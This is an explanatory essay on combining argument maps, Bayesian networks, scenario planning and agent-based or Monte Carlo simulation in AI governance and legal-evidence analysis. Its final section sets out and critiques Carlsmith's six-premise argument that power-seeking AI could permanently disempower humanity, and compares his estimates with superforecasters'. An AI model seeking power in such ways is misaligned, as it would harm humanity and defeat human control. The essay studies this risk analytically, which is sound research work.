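# Combining argument models, scenario planning and simulation in AI governance analysis

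## What argument models, scenarios and simulations each do

AI governance means the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements people use to try to steer artificial intelligence. Analysts who advise on it have to reason about systems nobody has built yet and rules nobody has tried, so records of the past are only partly useful. Three methods can help. An argument model breaks an argument into separate claims and states how they are linked, so that a reader can compute or check the conclusion from the premises. A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go, which planners use to test a plan, not as a single forecast. An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many separate actors follow rules and their interaction produces the overall outcome. The methods come from different fields, but an analyst can feed the results of one into another.

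One question in AI governance is whether the law should bar a company from releasing its most capable AI models until an outside body has tested them for dangerous abilities.

An argument model gives the analyst a conclusion and the premises it depends on. The conclusion might be that compulsory testing lowers the yearly chance of a serious incident from about 10 percent to 7, provided that compulsory tests catch as much as voluntary ones. A reader who doubts that premise can challenge it directly. In a scenario exercise, people play the actors in a scenario and decide as events unfold, which produces a sequence of moves and surprises rather than a probability. One company might release early to beat the deadline, another might rename its next model an "update", and the regulator might run out of qualified testers in the second year. With an agent-based model, the analyst might apply the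 testing rule to a hundred simulated developers and run the program a thousand times to get a distribution of outcomes. Incidents might fall in most runs but rise in a tenth of them because developers move their releases abroad. These results are invented, but their form is typical of each method.

### Argument models and Bayesian networks

The simplest argument model is an argument map, a diagram without numbers that shows which claims support or undercut others. The simplest version with numbers is a chain, in which the analyst estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones hold, then multiplies the probabilities. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses a chain of six premises. A chain makes it easy to find the cruxes of a disagreement, which are the claims that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about them.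 But a chain has only one route to its conclusion, so analysts usually use a Bayesian network when several causes contribute to one effect or one cause acts through two routes.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows without loops. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of the thesis behind AMTAIR (a tool for turning written arguments into such networks), uses the textbook case of wet grass. The table for the grass has four entries: it is wet with probability 0.99 if it rains and the sprinkler runs, 0.80 with rain alone, 0.90 with the sprinkler alone and 0.01 with neither. All the tables together fix the probability of every complete state of affairs:

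P(X1, ..., Xn) = ∏ P(Xi | direct causes of Xi)

The formula multiplies together the applicable entries, one from each table. Twenty yes-or-no variables have 1,048,576 joint states, but if none of them has more than three direct causes, 160 table entries are enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) states the condition this depends on: given the values of a variable's direct causes, nothing else in the diagram except its own downstream effects may carry further information about it. If the analyst has left out a common cause of two variables, the condition fails and the formula no longer holds.

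Now the testing law. Suppose half of all developers are careful and half careless. At present testing is voluntary, and 80 percent of the careful ones take the test against 20 percent of the careless. Carefulness and testing are the two direct causes of whether a serious incident follows within a year:

| Developer | Takes outside test | Chance of serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Yes | 2% |
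| Careful | No | 4% |
| Careless | Yes | 12% |
| Careless | No | 20% |

The probability that a developer is careful, takes the test and has an incident anyway is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.02, or 0.008. Adding up such products gives an overall incident rate of 10.4 percent. The rate is 4 percent among developers that take the test and 16.8 percent among those that don't.

Most of the fourfold gap between those last two figures is due to selection. Four in five of the tested developers are careful ones, which have fewer incidents anyway, and requiring everyone to test doesn't make anyone more careful. To compute the law's effect, the analyst has to treat it as an intervention, which means setting a variable by decision instead of observing its value. On the diagram, the analyst deletes the arrow from carefulness to testing, sets testing to "yes" for everyone and leaves the other tables alone. The incident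 rate under the law is then 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12, or 7 percent, rather than the 4 percent observed among tested developers. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(incident | test) is 0.04, while P(incident | do(test)) is 0.07.

Sometimes a correlation disappears entirely under intervention. In an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a potassium deficiency makes a woman both eat bananas and get migraines. If she has eaten a banana in the ordinary way, the probability of a migraine is about 0.65. If she decides to eat one as an intervention, it is 0.26, the same as if she decides not to.

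Many policies are weaker than a legal order. A subsidy for testing, for example, makes a developer more likely to take the test without overriding the developer's own reasons. This is called a soft intervention, and the analyst models it by keeping the arrow from those reasons to testing and changing the probabilities in the table. Careful developers will probably still be over-represented among the tested, so the selection problem returns when someone later measures whether the subsidy worked.

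The ban on loops stops modellers from directly representing feedback, such as when incidents cause public anger, anger brings stricter testing, and testing changes the number of incidents. They can work around this by giving each year its own copy of every variable, so that this year's incidents affect next year's testing, but this makes the network much larger and gives them many more numbers to guess.

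The absence of actors who respond is harder to fix. The calculation above kept the figure for careless developers at 12 percent after the law came in, but that figure described careless developers that had chosen to take a test. A company forced to take one may train its model to pass and change nothing else. If the figure is 18 percent instead, the rate under the law is 10 percent, compared with 10.4 percent without it, so almost all the benefit disappears. The analyst would have had to think of that response beforehand, because no calculation on the original network could produce it.

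### Agent-based models

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) centres its critique of AI regulation on how people adapt to rules. Paz argues that laws that sort AI systems into risk classes give companies a reason to split up a product, rename it or move it to another jurisdiction, so compliance can rise while the harm moves elsewhere. The argument is based on the general theory of complex systems, which does not establish how often this happens or how much harm moves. It is still a good reason to want a method that can represent people adapting to a rule.

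*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) proposes building agent-based models of regulation from four parts. The first is a set of actors of different types, with their own decision rules and capacity to adapt. The second is the environment they act in, which consists of markets, technical limits, existing law and flows of information. The third is the policy, represented as a change to that environment, such as a higher cost of release. The fourth is the measurement of outcomes, which should include side effects such as market concentration or superficial compliance by companies. The modeller can then try policies in combination and look for rules that strengthen or undermine one another.

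A toy case shows why interaction matters. Ten developers have signed a voluntary testing code. One of them will skip tests whatever happens. Another will skip as soon as one competitor has, the next once two have, and so on up to the last, which waits for nine. One defection sets off all the others, and the code collapses. Now make a single change: the developer that was waiting for one defector waits for two. The unconditional defector skips, nobody follows, and nine out of ten go on testing. A survey of average attitudes would hardly tell these two industries apart. (The sociologist Mark Granovetter published the original version in 1978, with a hundred people and a riot.)

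The same toy case shows the method's weakness. Its result depends on one detail of one actor's decision rule, and nobody knows that detail in real policy work. Paz concedes that such models are simplifications and says they are useful for revealing unintended consequences, not for prediction. That seems about right. The ten-developer model can't forecast whether developers would keep to a real code, but someone who has run it will ask what happens after the first defection.

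One way modellers can avoid making up a simulation's rules is to watch people play a game. i2Insights' *Agent-based modelling for knowledge synthesis and decision support* (2019) describes a role-playing game about a land-use conflict, after which the players explained their motives and the problems they had met. The researchers then programmed a simulation that copied the game, including its point system and the players' ways of deciding. Basing the rules on players' accounts is better than guesswork, though people don't always know why they did something.

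In the controlled experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants raced an opponent and chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Their choices depended on the opponent's last move and their own position in the race, and those who were behind leaned more towards Unsafe. A small set of conditional strategies reproduced this pattern. The result supports modelling developers with a rule such as "take more risk when behind" rather than giving each one a fixed appetite for risk. It doesn't show how a company's board would act with billions at stake.

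The newest source of behaviour is the language-model agent, a simulated actor that uses a large language model to make decisions. The modeller no longer has to specify behavioural rules, but still has to check whether the agent understands the situation. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) first tested whether language models from seven endpoints understood a similar race game, and then had them play it. Models could recall the rules well and still be poor at tracking the state of play or calculating expected payoffs. A legal move from such an agent is therefore weak evidence that it reasoned about the race in a way that matters for policy analysis.

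### Monte Carlo simulation and deep uncertainty

"Simulation" can also mean Monte Carlo simulation, which is easy to confuse with the agent-based kind. The analyst draws a model's uncertain inputs at random many times to get a distribution of results. The model doesn't need to include actors. In the network for the testing law, suppose the analyst thinks the share of careful developers could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, rather than exactly half. The incident rate for careless developers under a compulsory test could be anywhere from 4 to 20 percent. The computer picks a value from each range, calculates the overall rate under the law, records it and repeats. If every value in a range is equally likely and the two draws are independent, the average rate is still 7 percent. But individual results range from under 3 percent to nearly 15 percent, and about 15 percent of runs give a rate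 above 10 percent. A modeller can also apply this procedure to an agent-based model by drawing new decision rules for each run.

That figure of 15 percent is only as good as the two ranges and the assumption that the draws are independent, all of which someone has to supply. Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the right model, on the probabilities or on how to value the outcomes. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* classifies AI governance as deeply uncertain because analysts can't confidently list the possible futures, let alone assign probabilities to them. Monte Carlo simulation alone doesn't help in such cases. One response is robust decision making, which tests a plan in very many simulated futures to find the conditions under which it fails.

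There is decent evidence that forecasts of advanced AI belong in this class. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can score forecasters on the arrival of human-level AI, because it is a one-time event that has not yet occurred. Forecasters who score well on short, well-specified questions may not do as well on this one. The RAND report, which language models drafted and staff checked, also cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole 69-year gap. Within a year, the first median had moved 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier.

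### Whether scenarios can guide a choice without probabilities

*AI Clarity*, a 2024 research agenda from the AI think tank Convergence Analysis, starts from the unreliability of forecasts about AI. Its main evidence is a tournament on existential risks whose results were published in July 2023. Subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records on other questions, debated for months, but their estimates of the risk from AI did not converge. *AI Clarity* accepts that forecasting might improve but argues that strategy shouldn't rely on that. It recommends scenario planning as a complement, which means exploring a range of possible futures and then evaluating each candidate strategy across all of them. A strategy that does well in most of these futures is attractive even if nobody can predict which one will happen.

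Planners write scenarios in several forms. One is the long narrative, such as *AI 2027* (2025), which follows a single path from present systems to AI that automates AI research. Sarma and colleagues report a standing dispute about narratives. Supporters like the detail because it makes critics say which step they reject. Sceptics answer that individually plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. They are right that this can happen, since ten steps, each 90 percent likely given the ones before, have a joint probability of 35 percent. Another form is the grid, in which the planner picks two factors that matter and are hard to predict, such as the speed of progress and the degree of cooperation between states, and combines two values of each into four scenarios. Grids become impractical with many factors. Fourteen factors with three values each make 4,782,969 combinations, so any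 set that people can read is a small, chosen sample.

The main objection to Convergence's programme, made in *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, is that scenarios without numbers offer a rich story but little guidance on what to do. If compulsory testing looks wise in a fast-progress scenario and wasteful in a slow one, a planner with no view on which is more likely can't decide whether to require it. Sarma and colleagues also note that appeals to catastrophic possibilities can justify almost any amount of precaution. Scenarios without probabilities lend themselves to such appeals.

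A forecast alone has a similar defect. As Sarma and colleagues also observe, an official who knows that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. They want forecasts that are conditional on a policy, and they would use forecasts mostly to decide which scenarios deserve a plan, as defence ministries do when they prepare for wars they consider unlikely. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) agrees that planning under deep uncertainty must account for the range of possible outcomes, not just the most likely forecast. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, asks governments to pair scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections.

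The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because choosing between two strategies often requires knowing only whether a probability is above or below some threshold. Suppose compulsory testing prevents 9 units of harm if progress is fast and does 1 unit of net harm if progress is slow. It is then worth having whenever the chance of fast progress exceeds 10 percent. Experts who put that chance at 20, 40 and 80 percent can still recommend the same law. If their estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, the objection holds, and scenarios alone won't settle the choice. Convergence's approach is strongest when one option does well in nearly every scenario, and nobody can know whether one does before evaluating the options.

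### Four ways of joining the methods

An analyst can judge one argument under several scenarios by keeping the same diagram and changing its inputs. If only 20 percent of developers are careful, as in a scenario of fierce commercial racing, the testing law cuts the incident rate from 15.2 to 10 percent. If 80 percent are careful, as in a calm scenario, the law cuts it from 5.6 to 4 percent. Because the reduction is more than three times as large in the race, the analyst needs to find out how many developers are careful before arguing about the cost of the law. This method works only if the scenarios differ in nothing but their inputs. If racing also makes companies cheat on tests, the analyst has to change the table as well.

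A second way to combine these methods is to turn a scenario into a quantified model. The analyst breaks the story into steps, assigns each a rate or probability, usually estimated by experts, and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. The non-profit SaferAI has done this for cyberattacks that use AI. Readers can then judge each step separately, rather than only the story as a whole, and see which step contributes most of the risk. The model tends to leave out parts of the story that are hard to quantify, such as a minister's loss of nerve.

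A modeller can also fill a model's tables from a simulation. Where no data exist for an entry, the modeller fixes the direct causes at the relevant values, runs an agent-based model many times and counts the outcomes. If 130 of 1,000 runs with compulsory testing and fierce competition end in a serious incident, the entry is 0.13, with a sampling error of about one percentage point. The network then partly reflects adaptive behaviour that it can't represent itself. Each extra yes-or-no cause doubles the number of entries, so ten causes would need 1,024 batches of runs. Sampling error is a smaller concern than whether the simulated developers follow the right rules, because more runs won't correct wrong rules.

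Finally, an exercise can find claims that the model left out. Suppose the player running a company in the testing exercise renames a new model an update, and the law covers only new models. The network had no variable for what counts as a release, so calculations on it could not have revealed this loophole. The modeller adds the variable and an arrow from the cost of testing to the use of the loophole. The exercise supplies the claim and its place in the diagram. The probability has to come from elsewhere, because one player's move shows that the move is possible but is very weak evidence of how often real companies would make it.

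## Formal rules for weighing arguments across scenarios

People who disagree about the future often have many arguments but no probabilities that both sides accept. In *Formalizing Scenario Analysis* (2002), the computer scientists Peter McBurney and Simon Parsons proposed rules for that situation. Participants hold the same debate several times, each time from different starting assumptions, and record whether the disputed claim survives. The yes-or-no results are then combined in a weighted count across the scenarios. Planners already used scenarios heavily, especially on the UN's climate panel, but according to McBurney and Parsons there was no formal theory of how many to consider or how to reason across them.

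### When a claim survives a debate

Each debate is a formal game in which participants may assert a claim, ask for the argument behind it or attack that argument. An attack can be a rebuttal, which is an argument that the claim is false, or an undercut, which is an argument that one of the premises is false. McBurney and Parsons illustrated both in an earlier paper, *Risk Agoras* (2000), with an invented dispute over whether a chemical causes cancer in people.

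One participant argues that a chemical causes cancer in humans because it causes cancer in rats, and what causes cancer in an animal can be presumed to cause it in humans. Another rebuts this by arguing that the human body makes the chemical naturally, and that chemicals that occur naturally in the body don't cause cancer. A third undercuts the rebuttal by attacking its second premise, pointing out that rats also make the chemical naturally and it still gives them cancer.

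A claim counts as accepted if somebody has given a consistent argument for it and every argument attacking that argument has itself come under attack. On this definition the claim that the chemical causes cancer is accepted, since the only attack on it has met with an undercut. The opposite claim isn't, because nobody has answered the undercut. (The rules in *Risk Agoras* were cruder. They left both claims at "Plausible", because they registered attacks without checking whether anyone had replied.)

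The newer definition considers only one step beyond the attack. Suppose a fourth participant shows that rats don't make the chemical naturally. This attacks the undercut and so defends the rebuttal. But the undercut still counts as a defense of the original argument, even though it has been attacked itself. Read literally, the definition therefore allows both conclusions to be accepted, that the chemical causes cancer and that it doesn't. McBurney and Parsons acknowledge that this can happen within one debate. A stricter definition that followed the chain of attacks to its end would leave the question undecided.

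### From debates to a label

In this theory, a scenario is a set of assumptions plus a set of inference rules. The rules matter as much as the assumptions. In the dispute about the chemical, one scenario might allow inferences from rats to humans and another might forbid them, so the argument that the chemical causes cancer could not be made in the second. McBurney and Parsons use this to answer the objection that a good debate makes scenarios unnecessary. They want to know which side has the better arguments and under what circumstances.

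The analyst gives each scenario a weight *a* between 0 and 1. The result of its debate, *v*, is 1 if the claim is accepted and 0 if it isn't. The claim's support across the whole set is

support = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + ... + aₘvₘ) / (a₁ + a₂ + ... + aₘ)

The analyst also picks a small number ε, below 0.5, to fix how demanding the labels are. With ε at 0.05 they are:

| Label | Support needed |
|---|---|
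| Inevitable | exactly 1 |
| 95%-Certain | 0.95 or more |
| Probable | 0.5 or more |
| 5%-Possible | 0.05 or more |
| Open | none; any well-formed claim qualifies |

McBurney and Parsons apply this to a company deciding in 1990 whether to launch a worldwide satellite telephone service. The claim is that demand will be high. In the first scenario, ground-based mobile networks expand fast and customers want to use their phones everywhere, including outside network coverage, so demand is high. In the second, the networks expand just as fast but customers are content with their coverage, so demand is low. In the third, the networks don't expand and customers still want to use their phones everywhere, so demand is high. The scenarios have weights of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3. The claim is accepted in the first and third, so its support is (0.7 + 0.3) / 1.7, or 0.59. High demand is therefore Probable, but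 well short of 95%-Certain.

As it turned out, the ground networks spread, and Iridium, which launched such a service in late 1998, filed for bankruptcy the following August. One bad outcome doesn't refute a label of Probable. McBurney and Parsons were writing after the bankruptcy and offered the example only to illustrate the labels, not as a forecast. Each scenario contains a single argument that nobody attacks, so the example doesn't use the debating rules.

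The labels are an old convenience. *Dialectic Reasoning with Inconsistent Information* (1993), an early paper on attaching words to classes of argument, called the exercise an "interesting experiment" and recommended it for fields where reliable numbers are hard to get. But the labels can hide information that matters to someone worried about rare disasters. A claim accepted only in a scenario with 3 percent of the total weight gets the label Open, the same as a claim for which nobody has offered any argument. In *Chance Discovery and Scenario Analysis*, McBurney and Parsons look for important events that come out as true only in scenarios with a low combined likelihood.

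### What the weights do to the answer

The satellite weights add up to 1.7, although McBurney and Parsons call them likelihoods. Their rules permit this. In a companion paper, *Ensemble Theory* (2002), they discuss robots that are unsure of one another's resources and say it would be reasonable for the weights to sum to one if the scenarios exclude each other and cover every possibility. The satellite scenarios do exclude each other, so their probabilities can't be 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3. My guess is that 0.7 is the chance that ground networks expand, in which case the two expansion scenarios should have weights that add up to 0.7.

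The result depends on how the 0.7 is divided. An even split gives weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3, and support for high demand rises to 0.65. If customers who want to phone from everywhere get only a quarter of the 0.7, support is 0.475 and high demand is no longer Probable.

The list also omits the case in which the networks don't expand and customers are content with them as they are. Demand for satellite phones would presumably be low. Adding that scenario to the original three with a weight of 0.3 lowers support to 1.0 / 2.0, exactly the threshold for Probable, and any higher weight removes the label.

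McBurney and Parsons concede that conclusions may be sensitive to the weights, and they leave a procedure for choosing them to later work. They insist that the analyst set the weights from the characteristics of the scenarios, without regard to how the debates turn out. This is sensible, because otherwise an analyst could favour whichever scenario gave the answer they wanted. But because the weights are set independently of the debates, the theory gives no guidance on choosing the number that most affected the result in the example.

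The weights may represent how important or useful a scenario is, rather than how likely it is. "Probable" is then misleading, because a claim could get that label by holding in the scenarios people care about most. Even when the weights are likelihoods, support isn't a probability, because a claim and its negation can both be Probable, or both 75%-Certain, if both are accepted in enough debates. McBurney and Parsons conjecture that support would obey the laws of probability if participants could use rebuttals but not undercuts. Some further condition seems necessary, because when nobody has argued for or against a claim, the claim and its negation both have support of 0, but their probabilities would have to add up to 1.

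### Counting scenarios once, and stopping a debate

Including the same scenario twice would distort the count, so McBurney and Parsons supply a test for whether two scenarios are distinct, which the analyst applies without looking at the verdicts. Scenarios with different assumptions or inference rules are always distinct. If two scenarios share both, the analyst estimates the chance that new relevant information will reach either debate after it begins. If that chance is large for either debate, the scenarios count as two. If it is small for both, they count as one, because debates with the same starting point must reach the same verdict once participants have made every possible argument.

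A theorem backs the test. If the chance of new information is at most ε₁ in one debate and ε₂ in the other, the probability that identical scenarios end with the same verdict is at least

1 − ε₁ − ε₂

When the chances of new information are 5 and 10 percent, the two debates agree in the long run with a probability of at least 85 percent. This lower bound does not support McBurney and Parsons's inference that a large chance of new information makes agreement unlikely. With chances of 60 and 50 percent, the bound is minus 10 percent, which is uninformative, and the new information might easily leave both verdicts unchanged.

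The other half of the test is too permissive, because any difference in assumptions makes scenarios distinct. An analyst could split the second satellite scenario in two by an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the handsets. If both halves keep the weight of 0.7, support for high demand falls from 0.59 to 1.0 / 2.4, or 0.42. This is the double counting that the test was meant to prevent. Requiring the weights to sum to one would block it, because the halves would have to divide the original weight between them.

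Participants who have to stop a debate can use a similar bound to judge how far to trust its result. Suppose they have put forward every argument that the initial information allows, the claim stands accepted, and the chance of relevant new information later is at most 10 percent. Then the claim will remain accepted in the long run with a probability of at least 90 percent. McBurney and Parsons also prove that, in the long run, the latest verdict is at least as good a guide as any combination of earlier ones, so averaging over the history of a debate has no benefit.

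Someone still has to guess the 10 percent. McBurney and Parsons reply that scientists are often willing to estimate the chance that new findings will overturn an established theory. That is true, but their estimates may be inaccurate. The bound also concerns only whether a verdict will last, so a verdict based on a shared false assumption can be very stable if the group never hears anything new.

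The theorems are sound, but a proof can't show that people make better decisions by using the rules. McBurney and Parsons describe one intended application, a system they were developing with Cancer Research UK to advise patients about breast cancer, but they report no trial of it. Each combination of a patient's choices, such as whether to take a genetic test or have more children, would be a scenario with its own arguments about risk and treatment.

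### Arguments, scenarios and probabilities in a murder case

Researchers on legal evidence have also worked with arguments and scenarios, but on a harder problem. A court has to decide which scenario actually happened, so it can't settle for a claim that holds in most of them. *Arguments, scenarios and probabilities* (Verheij, Bex and colleagues, 2016) compares the three approaches in its title on a Dutch case in which a 16-year-old girl was raped and murdered. Two asylum seekers from a nearby centre were early suspects, but their DNA did not match. More than a decade later, investigators asked over 8,000 local men for samples, and one man's DNA matched a blood trace on the victim's coat. He confessed in detail, and the court sentenced him to 18 years.

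Argument analysis is best at representing the dispute between the two sides. The match supports the conclusion that the man was the source of the trace, which in turn supports the conclusion that he attacked her. A defence lawyer might reply that the laboratory contaminated the sample. The lawyer accepts that the profiles match but denies that, in these circumstances, a match reveals the source. Verheij and colleagues call this an undercut, but they use the word differently from McBurney and Parsons.

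A scenario ties the evidence together in a coherent story about who met whom and what followed, and suggests what else investigators should find if the story is true. One theory that Verheij and colleagues review combines scenarios with arguments by counting the evidence for and against each scenario. The four items of evidence are the body, the DNA match, the confession and an asylum seeker's failure to match. Three support the scenario in which the convicted man is guilty, and none contradicts it. One supports the scenario in which the asylum seeker is guilty, and one contradicts it. These counts are crude, since a vague witness statement would count for as much as a DNA match, and Verheij and colleagues recommend them only for comparing scenarios and guiding the search for evidence.

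Stories can also mislead. Verheij and colleagues cite experiments in which people believed a well-constructed false story more readily than a badly constructed true one. In this case, some people might have found the asylum-seeker scenario more plausible from the start because it fitted a stereotype.

Probability theory supplies the degrees of uncertainty that the other two approaches lack. The court put the chance that a random man would match the trace at about 1 in 1.5 × 10²¹. Verheij and colleagues start with 8,001 equally likely men, so the matching man begins with a probability of 1/8001 of being the source. After the match it is

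1 / (1 + 8000 × 0.66 × 10⁻²¹)

which is as close to certainty as anyone could ask. But the tiny figure covers only coincidence. Suppose contamination produced a false match once in 10,000 tests, a rate invented here for illustration. The same calculation, on the match alone, would then give 56 percent. The lawyer's undercut is exactly the kind of argument that tells the person doing the calculation to include that possibility. Leaving the numbers to experts isn't a safeguard in itself, either. Verheij and colleagues point to the wrongful convictions of Lucia de Berk and Sally Clark, where statistically trained expert witnesses made the decisive errors.

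### Putting a scenario inside a Bayesian network

Verheij and colleagues describe a method, which Charlotte Vlek developed with several of them, for representing the coherence of a story in a Bayesian network. The modeller gives each event in the scenario its own variable and adds a scenario node, a variable that stands for the whole story and has an arrow to every event. If the scenario is true, all its events must have happened, so the modeller gives each event a probability of 1 in that case. Nobody observes the scenario node directly, but it starts with a prior probability, and evidence about the events raises or lowers it.

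Suppose a scenario in which the same man commits an assault and a killing has a prior probability of 10 percent. If the scenario is false, each event still has a 20 percent chance of having happened, independently of the other. The prior probability of the killing is then 28 percent. Proof of the assault raises the probability of the scenario to 36 percent, which in turn raises that of the killing to 49 percent, although no new evidence bears on the killing directly. Verheij and colleagues call this transfer of evidential support. The Dutch case was in a similar position after the DNA match and before the confession, when investigators had strong evidence of the sexual assault but little evidence of who did the killing.

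The modeller builds the transfer into the model, so its appearance in the results doesn't confirm that people are right to reason this way. Its size depends on the prior and on how often the events occur outside the scenario, and both are usually guesses. When the case needs more detail, the modeller can also unfold an event into a smaller scenario with its own node. *Building Bayesian Networks for Legal Evidence with Narratives* (Vlek, Prakken and colleagues, 2014) applies the full design method to another Dutch case, the Anjum murders. Verheij and colleagues note that the networks need more numbers than anyone usually has and grow too large to explain easily to a court.

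One remedy for the second problem is to turn the network back into arguments. A program looks for pairs in which learning one thing makes another more probable, and treats each pair as a rule of inference. The rule's strength is the probability of the conclusion given the premises, divided by its probability without them. If a further fact would push this ratio below one, the program flags that fact as an undercut. The published example contains either an error or an unexplained change of measure. Under the stated formula, the DNA match can raise the matching man's probability by a factor of at most 8,001, but the list of extracted rules gives a strength of 1.2 × 10²⁵. The method also produces many near-duplicate arguments, and its computing requirements grow exponentially with the size of the network.

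Verheij and colleagues describe an alternative that needs very few numbers. In each suspect's scenario, his DNA is certain to match the trace. The asylum seekers' DNA doesn't match, so the probability of their scenarios falls to zero. (Under McBurney and Parsons's rules, a refuted scenario would keep its weight until somebody changed it.) The match leaves two scenarios, one in which the matching man is guilty and one in which another man left the trace. After the confession, the modeller sets the probability of the man's guilt to 1. Verheij and colleagues acknowledge that this last step is a new assumption that doesn't follow from the rest of the model. They consider it reasonable when even the defence can't propose an alternative.

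### Checking the networks against a simulated crime

Nobody can check such a network against a real trial, because the true probabilities are unknown. Van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues (2023), in *Using Agent-Based Simulations to Evaluate Bayesian Networks for Criminal Scenarios*, avoided this problem by simulating an invented crime. Two agents, a young potential thief and an older person carrying something valuable, walk around a digital copy of the main square in Groningen. The thief steals only after getting close, if the object seems valuable enough and its owner vulnerable enough. In other runs, the owner drops the object or nothing happens. Cameras and a psychological report provide evidence.

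After 10,000 runs, the researchers knew how often each outcome occurred with each combination of evidence. They compared these frequencies with the answers from networks they had built by hand around scenarios and networks an algorithm had learned from the simulation data. Both kinds came close to the true frequencies for most combinations of evidence. This is better support than a worked example can give, but it comes from a small artificial world with full probabilistic information, which no court has. It is therefore little evidence that a network would be accurate if most of its probabilities were guesses.

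The three scenarios were theft, accidental loss and "neither", so they covered every possibility. Real lists of scenarios are often incomplete, as in the satellite example, which missed a case. *Evaluating Methods for Scenario Reasoning using Bayesian Networks* (Van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of building the networks with and without a complete list. All performed well when the list was complete, but some gave scenario probabilities that differed from the simulated truth when it wasn't. Defining a scenario as the conjunction of its events worked well in both settings.

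## Turning a written argument into a probability network

Van Leeuwen and colleagues could check their networks because they had programmed the crime themselves. An argument about future AI is written in prose, so someone has to decide which sentences are the claims, how they connect and what probabilities to assign. Researchers have done this several times for Joseph Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI systems could permanently disempower humanity.

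### Six premises and their product

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand fairly accurately what gaining or keeping power over people would achieve. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true.

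| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
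| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss of humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives the incentives premise 80 percent because he expects planning and strategic awareness to help with many useful tasks, though he leaves some chance that collections of specialised systems will do those tasks instead. He gives the third premise only 40 percent, partly because ordinary testing should expose many power-seeking systems before release and companies have reasons not to release a system they don't trust. He doubts the fourth mainly because he expects smaller accidents to come first and provoke a response. On the fifth, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of humans losing control. He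 admits he hasn't thought much about the sixth.

The product of the premises' probabilities is about 5 percent. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises, such as one caused by systems that don't meet the APS definition. He also asks readers not to take the numbers too seriously. When he entered low and high estimates for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood.

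In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent, without giving new figures for the premises. The total would double if he raised the third premise from 40 to 80 percent because safe systems looked harder to build, or if he raised the fifth by the same amount because recovery after a disaster looked less likely. Someone deciding how to respond to the higher estimate would want to know which premise had changed.

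### Whether a long chain lowers the answer

One objection to arguments of this form is that they invite the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so every extra premise pulls the product down. Someone who never goes above 90 percent can't get past 53 percent with six premises, however convinced they are of the conclusion. People may also judge later premises without fully assuming that the earlier ones are true. If companies want APS systems and safe ones are much harder to build, a trillion-dollar accident should look more likely than it does given only what we know today. The product is also only a lower bound on the conclusion's probability, because the conclusion can be true even when a premise is false.

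Carlsmith raises these problems himself. He answers that leaving a claim whole carries the opposite risk, because it can hide how many separate things have to happen, and he repeats this in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. That seems right, but it doesn't show which error is larger. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gives about 5 percent. This is only weak evidence that the length of the chain does no harm, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent across versions.

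Another commenter on the draft report objected that a 5 percent risk means 95 percent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too confident. Restating the same probability this way changes which side seems to need an argument, and that matters when people are guessing.

There is some evidence from other forecasters. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters for a probability for each premise and for all six together. They answered alone at first, then challenged one another on a shared platform and revised their answers. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reports the medians of their final forecasts, from May 2023:

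| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

When asked directly for the probability that all six premises were true, the superforecasters gave 1 percent, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. Critics of long chains would predict a gap in that direction, but it could arise even if every superforecaster multiplied correctly, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three forecasters answer two questions with 20 and 90 percent, 90 and 20 percent, and 20 and 20 percent. The median for each question is 20 percent,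 so the product of the medians is 4 percent. But two of the three forecasters have a product of 18 percent, which makes the median product 18 percent.

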